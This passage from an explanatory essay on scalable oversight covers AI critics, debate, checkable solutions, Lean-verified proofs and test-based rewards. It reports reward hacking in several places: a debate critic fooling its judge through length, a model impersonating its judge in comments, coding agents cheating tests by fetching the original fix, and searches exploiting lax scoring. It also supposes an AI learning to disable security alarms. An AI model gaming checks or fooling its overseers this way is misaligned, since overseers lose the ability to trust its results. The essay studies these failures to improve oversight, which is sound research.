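Counting how often players recognise the best move would not be enough. Suppose the program's move raises a player's expected score by 10 percentage points compared with the player's own choice, and the tempting mistake lowers it by 10. If players rate the program's move highest a share $b$ of the time and the mistake highest a share $m$ of the time, an agent that follows their ratings has an average margin of

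$$10b - 10m = 10(b-m).$$

If players on sight prefer the program's move 25% of the time and the mistake 15% of the time, the margin is only one point. Explanations that changed these figures to 55% and 10% would raise the margin to 4.5 points. But if explanations raised both figures by the same amount, the margin would not change, however many more players recognised the good move. Having AI critics argue about the moves would be a natural extension.

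Hindsight might be the least useful condition. If one move wins 60% of games and another wins 50%, a single game is very weak evidence of which is better. Even after 200 games with each, the expected difference would be only about two standard errors. The group that saw the trial could judge the moves better than the group that had experienced the consequences, because the trial would contain far more outcomes.

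### Stories

The main thing to check about a short story is how a reader responds to it. If the overseer wants a story that she will enjoy, she knows whether the agent has succeeded once she has read it. Her approval at that point differs little from her approval in hindsight, so it is almost as informative as the outcome, except about qualities that take time to show, such as whether she will want to reread the story in ten years.

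Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue that recognising a compelling story is easier than writing one, even for the same language model. To test this, they had a model write several stories in response to a prompt, compare every pair, and select the story that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the selected story with a single ordinary attempt. It preferred the selected story more than half the time even when the first model had only two to choose from, and this advantage grew with the number of stories. The advantage was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. However, two language models may like the same things for reasons that human readers don't share.

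In their training experiment, a frozen copy of the 4-billion-parameter model compared pairs of stories and rewarded the one it judged better, while another copy learned from those rewards. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The original model was also the overseer, so in these readers' judgment the trained model had outperformed its overseer. On the chess rating scale, winning 70.5% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of about 150 points, which is clear but not overwhelming.

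Motwani and colleagues helped the overseer by giving it a list of criteria that it might not have thought to apply. They introduced a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the weight, so that the model could not exploit the same few weaknesses throughout training. When they instead scored stories against a fixed list, the score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, the model trained on changing criteria beat the original model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed list. Although the overseer could recognise a better story, the model could still learn to write stories that merely satisfied the list.

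When a story is meant for other people, the overseer's approval is a prediction of whether they will like it. An editor may know what she likes and still misjudge what the public will like, as the Obama campaign's staff did with emails they had written themselves. The overseer's judgments therefore need to agree with those of the intended readers. Two literary critics who always agree with each other may still be poor judges of a thriller for commuters.

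The normal model of best-of-n selection shows how much recognising good options could matter. Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts and submits the one the editor would rate highest. If her ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with readers' enjoyment, readers would enjoy the chosen draft 1.25 standard deviations more than an average one. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain would be 0.5 standard deviations. If the aim were instead her own enjoyment, and her ratings predicted it perfectly, the gain would be 2.5.

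## Whether critics and explanations let people judge more options

The grandmasters could at least follow the lines of play that explained AlphaZero's moves. Christiano describes a harder case, in which an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The overseer is gambling if she approves the design, but if she refuses every such proposal, she permanently gives up many options, probably including some of the best.

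Researchers have tried three ways of helping the overseer judge options. A critic, usually another AI model, points to a specific flaw, so she only has to confirm that the flaw is real. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and she decides which made the better case. Developers can also train an AI to write solutions that a weaker judge can check, so she can follow the argument herself. Critics mostly help her reject bad options, but she also needs enough confidence to accept the accelerator design.

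### Confirming a flaw that somebody else found

If the clinic manager overlooked the risk that automated triage poses to urgent patients, a critic could point out that the system puts patients who describe a heart attack as indigestion at the back of the queue. She could confirm this in minutes by typing in the symptoms.

The best-known early test of such critics used computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique AI-written programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and recorded them, so the researchers knew of at least one flaw in each. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

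McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique and found a serious problem 24% of the time. Second reviewers without critiques found serious problems in only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors the critic, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers it had flagged. Most of its reports also didn't lead to a much lower rating. People working with the critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone, but more than people working without it.

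False alarms take time to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI critic that reviews all of the company's code changes. They want it to report a possible bug only if

$$pB - V - (1-p)F > 0,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the report is correct, $B$ is what catching the bug saves, $V$ is the cost of checking the report, and $F$ is the further harm from a false alarm. If catching the bug saves ten hours, checking takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another two, the critic should report anything with more than a 25% chance of being a real bug. The critic comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code.

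Trębacz and colleagues accept that the critic will miss some bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. This is sensible, but it means that when the critic reports no bugs, that is weaker evidence that the code is sound. An overseer who can't follow an accelerator design would have to rely on the same kind of evidence to approve it. Suppose a critic finds a flaw the overseer can confirm in 90% of unsound designs. If half of all designs are sound, a design with no confirmed flaw has a 91% chance of being sound. If only one in a thousand is sound, the chance is 1%. An agent that can predict the critic's reports could also search for designs whose flaws the critic misses.

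### Sparing experts the invalid proofs

The rare-option problem is familiar in mathematics, where AI systems can now write proofs faster than experts can read them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) divides the critic's job in two. An AI model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller parts of it. A validator, which can be the same model, then checks each one several times to judge whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Experts see only the proofs that pass.

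Critics help because judging a named error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie and colleagues measured how well the model gpt-oss-120b separates good cases from bad ones, using a standard scale on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. On research-level problems, the model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. This supports Christiano's claim, in his debate with Wentworth, that confirming a specific flaw is much easier than finding it.

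If a share $p$ of proofs is valid, and the filter rejects a share $t$ of invalid proofs and $m$ of valid ones, then for every valid proof that reaches the experts, they have to read

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p(1-m)}$$

proofs in total. The table applies this formula to the research-level results, with the filter allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. The shares of valid proofs are invented.

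| Filter | Invalid proofs rejected | Proofs read per valid one, if 1 in 10 is valid | If 1 in 1,000 is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 36% | 7.1 | 675 |
| Separate search and validation | 58% | 5.0 | 443 |
| The same, with a specially trained validator | 62% | 4.6 | 397 |

When valid proofs are rare, experts could find about 50% more of them in the same reading time. Averaged over several tests, separating the two jobs reduced the number of invalid proofs experts had to read by 46%, or by 57% with the trained validator. The filter could perform worse on new problems, because Nie and colleagues set its strictness using the same proofs they tested it on.

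The method has also found mistakes in real research, in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions held after repairs. Nie and colleagues also used the method to check the work of a system that proved three open conjectures related to the Langlands programme, a set of deep connections between number theory and other parts of mathematics. Experts confirmed those proofs too. In each case the experts could understand the mathematics once they knew where to look. The filter saves them time, but it doesn't help them judge a proof that passes the filter if they can't follow it.

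An assistant can also save time by choosing which claims the overseer checks. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers 64 candidates that combine six yes-or-no claims in every possible way. Checking the six claims is enough to identify the right candidate, while checking whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks to have more than a 95% chance of finding it. Real candidates rarely divide into separate claims this neatly, but a manager comparing similar plans can still save time by checking only the claims on which the leading plans differ.

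### Hearing both sides

A critic's report can be wrong, so the overseer may want to hear a reply. In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers proposed debate for overseeing AI in 2018, and in early experiments it helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. An overseer puzzled by an accelerator design has a different problem, because she can read the whole design and still not understand it.

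*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with people. Its 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading a single debate, and about half began with a false belief about the subject. For comparison, other participants heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true statement or the false one.

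| What the participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Judged alone after a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Judged in a group with weighted votes after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Judged alone after hearing one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement among people judging alone after a debate is unlikely to be chance, but their accuracy afterwards was modest. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right afterwards, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven. So the debates corrected some false beliefs, but this is only weak evidence that they helped people recognise the truth. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain could easily be chance.

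*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that people judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. People who already accepted mainstream scientific views benefited most.

Results with AI judges are mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model wrote answers and criticised them, and the weaker one judged. Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the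 critic's claims instead of summarising them. Three pairs met both conditions. Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

For those three pairs, criticism reduced the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. When good answers are rare, most of the answers the judge accepts would still be bad. For example, if only one answer in a thousand were good and the rate fell from 30% to 21%, more than 99% of the accepted answers would be bad.

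The weakest judges may do better when AI systems collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI systems work through their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened those of stronger judges.

### A measured margin over the judge

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much a critic can increase a trained model's lead over its overseer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. This weaker model could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself.

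| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on test problems | Margin over the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 5.9 points |
| Judge who also reads a critic's objections | 74.7% | 8.0 points |
| The true answers | 77.3% | 10.6 points |

Even without a critic's help, the judge could train a model to solve more problems than the judge itself could. Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between learning from the judge alone and learning from the true answers. Accuracy also stayed high with the critic, whereas without it accuracy fell after its peak as the model learned tricks such as adding comments that impersonated the judge. This is some support for Shah's idea of treating a judge and a debater together as the overseer.

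Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it learned to win almost every argument by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong. They think fooling the judge is probably the default result of training with debate, and that the limit also prevents the critic from properly explaining some subtle errors.

### Solutions that a weaker judge can check

Training a model only to get right answers can make its solutions harder to understand. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found this with school mathematics problems. They gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training continued, the model solved more problems, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its work.

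To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a much smaller model to predict whether solutions were right. They then trained the solver in two roles, rewarding it in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the small model and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. The small model then learned from both kinds of solution, and the process repeated. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they could judge the untrained model's, although the solver had become much more accurate. Encouragingly, solutions written for a small AI judge also became easier for people to judge. But the sneaky solutions seemed to become harder for people to catch, according to a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

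The checkable solver was less accurate, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the loss at 20 percentage points, with the checkable solver right about 60% of the time and the solver trained only for accuracy right about 80% of the time.

Paying this tax can be worthwhile. Suppose an overseer can't judge the more accurate solver's work at all and accepts everything. From 100 problems she gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Suppose that with the checkable solver she accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives her 57 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 39 rejections. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, the checkable solver is better when

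$$57 - 4c > 80 - 20c,$$

which means when $c$ is above about 1.4. A failed particle accelerator would easily meet that condition.

Kim and Lee try to avoid losing accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model can check. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with only 22.3% for their version of the original method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, which don't exist for new accelerator designs. Developers would have to hope that a model that learned to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers would also do so for problems without them.

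A clear explanation can also persuade people who haven't checked it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

### What hints can't convey

Christiano argues that asking the agent to explain its proposals may not be enough, partly because the overseer sometimes needs hints to see why an action is bad, and an agent seeking her approval has no reason to provide them. A critic or a debate opponent does have a reason, but it also has to make her understand the problem. Kenton and colleagues found that this can be the harder part. When they trained the critic using the true answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but made only slow progress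 in convincing the judge.

His other reason is that an agent can know things because of complicated regularities in its training data. An AI that has studied thousands of accelerators might predict that a certain arrangement of magnets will work because it resembles successful ones in hundreds of small ways. The overseer may have no short argument to check. She could examine the same data, but Christiano sees no guarantee that she would learn as much from it as the agent did.

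The overseer could still approve the accelerator design because the agent's similar proposals have worked before. Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning is too useful to give up, but it brings back the original danger, because the agent may have information showing that the design only looks good. For example, if an AI defending a computer network has earned approval whenever no attack was visible, it may have learned to disable the alarms. Better AI assistants might eventually let the overseer understand the accelerator design, but by then the agent may be proposing more sophisticated designs that she can't follow.

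## Mathematics, code and other domains where checking is cheap

An overseer can confidently approve a mathematical proof that nobody can follow if a computer has checked every step, whereas approving an accelerator design that nobody can follow is risky. The widest recorded margins over human overseers are in mathematics and other work that can be checked easily and exactly. In software, such checks cover only part of what people want.

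### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer, and mathematicians most often use the language Lean for it. According to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of checked mathematics.

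A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof. The kernel, a small program at the heart of Lean, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. For example, Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 with an operation $S$ that gives the next number, so 1 is $S(0)$ and 2 is $S(1)$. Addition has two rules: $a + 0 = a$, and $a + S(b) = S(a+b)$. The proof that two and two make four is then

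$$2+2 = 2+S(1) = S(2+1) = S(S(2+0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.$$

Each step in a Lean proof applies a rule or a definition, so a computer can confirm it without any insight into numbers. Proofs of deep theorems use the same kind of step, but far more of them. Someone writing a proof can put "sorry" where part of it should go, and Lean provisionally treats the statement as proved. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses this to "prove" that 2 = 2. Anyone judging a finished proof therefore has to check that it contains no such gaps.

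If the kernel has no bugs, it never accepts a proof with a wrong step, so it removes the limit that a fallible judge places on wider search. An AI can fail a million times, and the proof that finally passes is as trustworthy as if it had come first. How far the AI can outperform its overseer then depends only on how well it searches.

### What a person still has to judge

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what it should. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is a whole number of at least 3. Someone who forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 can easily write a false version, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

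That mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. Lean's whole numbers can't be negative, so 4 − 7 is 0 in Lean. Suppose someone writes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as the claim that for every such $n$ there are primes $p$ and $q$ with $n - p - q = 0$. Any prime $p$ larger than $n$ makes $n - p - q$ equal to 0 whatever $q$ is, so this version has a trivial proof. An agent rewarded for proofs could well find it, and the kernel would accept it because it is a valid proof of the statement as written.

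Long formal statements are harder to check. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry, and the formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions. He thinks the existence of a proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it easy to prove.

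Some papers come with Lean code that doesn't state their main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, which took its models an average of three hours each. Buzzard reports that this is true of about 38 of the 290 that came with Lean code. OpenAI never said the code stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily be misled.

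### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function $\zeta(s)$ that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12, \quad \text{unless } s \text{ is } -2, -4, -6, \ldots$$

where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is the real part of the complex number $s$. People had already written this statement in Lean, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could adjust it to suit a later proof.

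On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

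Lean's users certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, as the Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because an earlier bug in Lean could have let false proofs through, users also ran several other checkers, some written in different programming languages. Two of these have been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

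On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version, about 220 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed six checkers in a five-hour run. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and derived the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proved.

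Mathematicians accepted the proof before they understood it, although none of them had been able to find one in 167 years. Alpöge deserves part of the credit, since the work took months of expert guidance. But the people who certified the result could not have produced it. Most of them only had to judge whether a short statement was the right one and whether the checkers had run properly.

Checking a proof is much less conclusive when it has no formal version. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that aimed to prove the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours. If they had found none, that would have been only weak evidence that the draft was right.

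Some mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true as well as be certain that it is. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results that Lean has verified, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he knows a theorem is true only once he has studied the proof and convinced himself. If an overseer wants to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true, she can't use a proof checker to find out whether the agent has succeeded.

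### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with two rows,

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad - bc, \qquad \operatorname{perm}\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix} = ad + bc.$$

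For a table with $n$ rows, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of $n!$ products, which is more than two billion billion when $n$ is 20. The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it in about $n^3$ steps. The new proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

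Both proofs have Lean versions, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). A proof can rule out every possible shortcut, which testing can't do because there are infinitely many formulas to try.

### Where the curve seeds came from

An AI can outperform its overseer by a wide margin without a deep argument. In October 2026, Claude solved a puzzle about widely used encryption standards largely by searching in the right place.

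In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to verify digital signatures. Each curve came from a 20-byte number called a seed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, as Anthropic recounts in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Cryptographers worried that the NSA might have tried many seeds until one gave a curve it could break. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did put a backdoor in a different standard.

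Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who produced the seeds, recalled making them by scrambling a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he couldn't remember the exact words, according to *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023). A reward for finding the source went unclaimed for three years. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and it found the answer in under 30 minutes.

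The joke was a false memory. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the program Solinas used started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock, in seconds since the start of 1970, and divided its output into 20-byte pieces. It tried each piece as a seed and rejected those that gave unsuitable curves. For the curve P-256, the clock read 871,696,354, in the early hours of 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd piece.

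Valsorda, who had offered the reward, wrote a separate program to confirm this. Anyone can run such a program and see the published seeds appear, and the match can't be luck. The years 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds, so ten thousand pieces for each second would give $6.3 \times 10^{11}$ candidates, out of about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$ possible 20-byte numbers. The chance that an unrelated search of this size would hit a particular seed is less than one in $10^{36}$.

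Cook describes the work as a lot of brute force, plus some cleverness in deciding what to try. A person could have tried the same thing and would have recognised the answer immediately. The answer was hard to find partly because the best available clue was misleading, so leaving that clue out of the request may have helped.

The exact check shows where the seeds came from, but it doesn't fully settle whether the NSA chose them honestly. The method produces about twice as many suitable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda couldn't explain why the others were missing. But he calculates that even an agency free to choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. A known proposal for planting a weak curve would have used 70 bits, about a trillion times as many. The match therefore rules out that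 proposal, but only when combined with an argument that people had to judge for themselves.

### Searching for better programs

Unlike the seed puzzle, which had one right answer, many problems have better and worse answers. If a computer can score those answers, it can use the best ones so far to guide the search. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, did this with a language model in 2023.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns a puzzle related to the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. There are 81 cards, and the largest collection that contains no set has 20. With eight features there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ cards, and nobody knows how large a collection with no set can be. Mathematicians had found one with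 496 cards. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) reports that FunSearch found one with 512.

The search worked as follows:

1. A person wrote a short program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a set. The program lacked only the rule for assigning priorities.
2. A language model read some of the best rules found so far and wrote a new one.
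3. A computer ran the program with the new rule and counted the cards it kept.
4. The system saved rules that worked, discarded those that crashed, and returned to the second step, for about a million attempts in all.

Most attempts can be useless because each one takes so little computation to check. For any two cards, exactly one third card completes a set. A collection of 512 cards contains 130,816 pairs, so a computer only has to confirm that no pair's third card is in the collection. The search also produces a short rule instead of a list of cards, so mathematicians can read it and look for ideas.

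AlphaEvolve, a more general successor from 2025, can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, took about 150 attempts to improve on one of AlphaEvolve's arrangements of circles in a square.

These systems also find faults in the scoring. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found it very good at exploiting their scoring programs, for example where they were too forgiving about rounding errors. A tolerance of a millionth might never matter to a person solving such a problem by hand, but a search that runs for thousands of rounds can learn to exploit it. Exact arithmetic removes that loophole, but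 a scoring program that measures the wrong thing has no such simple fix.

### Code that passes and code worth keeping

Running a program's tests often takes little effort, and coding models rewarded for passing tests have improved quickly. But the people who maintain software might still reject a change that passes the tests if it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to modify later.

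FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Models that can solve famous problems in mathematics still fall well short of this standard. Finding a good change by trying many versions is also much harder under this standard, because no maintainer has time to judge ten thousand of them.

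A company that produces code faster has to find more time to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

The constant share of reverted changes is good evidence that the firm didn't simply fill its software with broken code. But because the number of changes doubled, the number of reverted changes doubled too. Developers also revert only faults that somebody noticed and thought serious enough to undo, so the count misses code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. More changes also take longer to review. A developer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing ten changes would need ten hours to review twenty with the same care. And doubling the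 number of changes is mainly a gain in speed, which doesn't show that the AI found better solutions than the developers would have.

### When tests become the reward

Training a model on test results rewards it for exploiting whatever the tests miss. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) studied this with tasks based on real changes to software projects. The team split each change into a fix and a set of tests, and confirmed that the tests failed on the old code and passed with the fix. This shows that the tests distinguish the old code from the fixed code, but not that they match the instructions. Some instructions referred to private discussions that the model couldn't see, and some tests required it to reproduce a typo.

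The team used an AI judge to remove such tasks and monitored the model's actions for cheating, such as downloading the original fix. The table shows the results on three sets of software problems. The last row assumes that every pass was either honest or obtained by cheating.

| Share of problems on which the model passed the tests | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
| By cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
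| Honestly | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| In total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model solved 50% more problems with the safeguards, but its total score was almost eight points lower, so the total alone is misleading.

The Qwen Team argues that checking code has become harder than writing it. This is plausible if checking means establishing that a program does everything its user wanted, but plainly false if it means running a given set of tests. Software can therefore support Wentworth's doubts under the first meaning or Leike's optimism under the second. The team concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, and that developers have to keep improving their checks.

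### Checks written by machines

AI could also help by writing the checks. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug. They then ran the checkers on 4,993 attempts they had already labelled right or wrong.

The models' checkers rejected 79% to 96% of wrong attempts but accepted only 21% to 70% of right ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of wrong attempts and accepting 67.4% of right ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, most rejections of right attempts came from checkers that rejected every attempt at their task. In the bank example, a checker's list of permitted operations left out a harmless query, so the checker rejected all nine correct solutions.

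Stricter checkers are usually better when good options are rare, but a checker that accepts nothing is useless. It also lowers the average false acceptance rate, which makes the other checkers look better than they are. Suppose that a third of a model's checkers reject everything and the rest wrongly accept 9% of bad attempts. The average rate is then 6%, but every accepted answer has passed one of the checkers with the 9% rate. Developers can find the useless checkers by testing each one on a solution they know to be correct. They also need to test different correct solutions, because a checker may accept only the one its author had in mind.

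Published benchmarks also have faulty checkers. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because the supplied checkers or answer keys were defective. In 35 of the 45, the checker counted skipped tests as passes. An agent trained on those tasks could have earned its reward by preventing the tests from running.

### What makes the margin wide

The margin is widest when the criterion is exact, checking a candidate costs little, and the check covers everything the overseer cares about.

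| Task | Is the criterion exact? | Cost of checking one candidate | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Hours of computing | Why it is true |
| Finding the source of the curve seeds | Yes | Almost nothing | Why some suitable seeds were missing |
| Collecting cards without a set | Yes | Almost nothing | Whether a larger collection exists |
| Writing code that passes tests | Yes | Usually little | Untested behaviour and ease of maintenance |
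| Writing code that a maintainer would merge | No | A skilled person's time | Faults the maintainer misses |

An exact criterion can still be the wrong one, as with the version of Goldbach's conjecture that has a trivial proof. No checker can compare the criterion with what people meant, so a person has to. The comparison takes little work for the Riemann hypothesis and a great deal for the classification of finite simple groups.

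A check can also be easy to run but take a lot of work to create. Once good tests exist, a computer can apply them to a million programs, but a company that needs new tests for every change may save little work. Wei's verifier's law, that AI is easy to train on tasks that are easy to verify, therefore depends on whether people can reuse the same check many times.

Incomplete checks are the hardest to notice, because every result looks like a success. Suppose the clinic manager wants a better staff rota. She can write down her rules, such as two people for every session and nobody working more than eight sessions a week, and a computer can check a million rotas against them in seconds. The agent could easily find a rota that fills more sessions than any she could devise. But if she forgot to rule out sessions staffed only by trainees, the agent would choose them whenever that freed an experienced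 doctor to fill another gap.

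## Research, medicine and other domains where results arrive late

A computer can check a staff rota in seconds, but it can take years to learn whether a research project was worth funding or whether a new drug saves lives. An overseer who approves a project or drug before then is judging it by its predicted results. If she overrates a certain kind of proposal, an agent trained on her approval will learn to produce more proposals of that kind, and will keep doing so until the first results come in.

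### What a five-year wait costs

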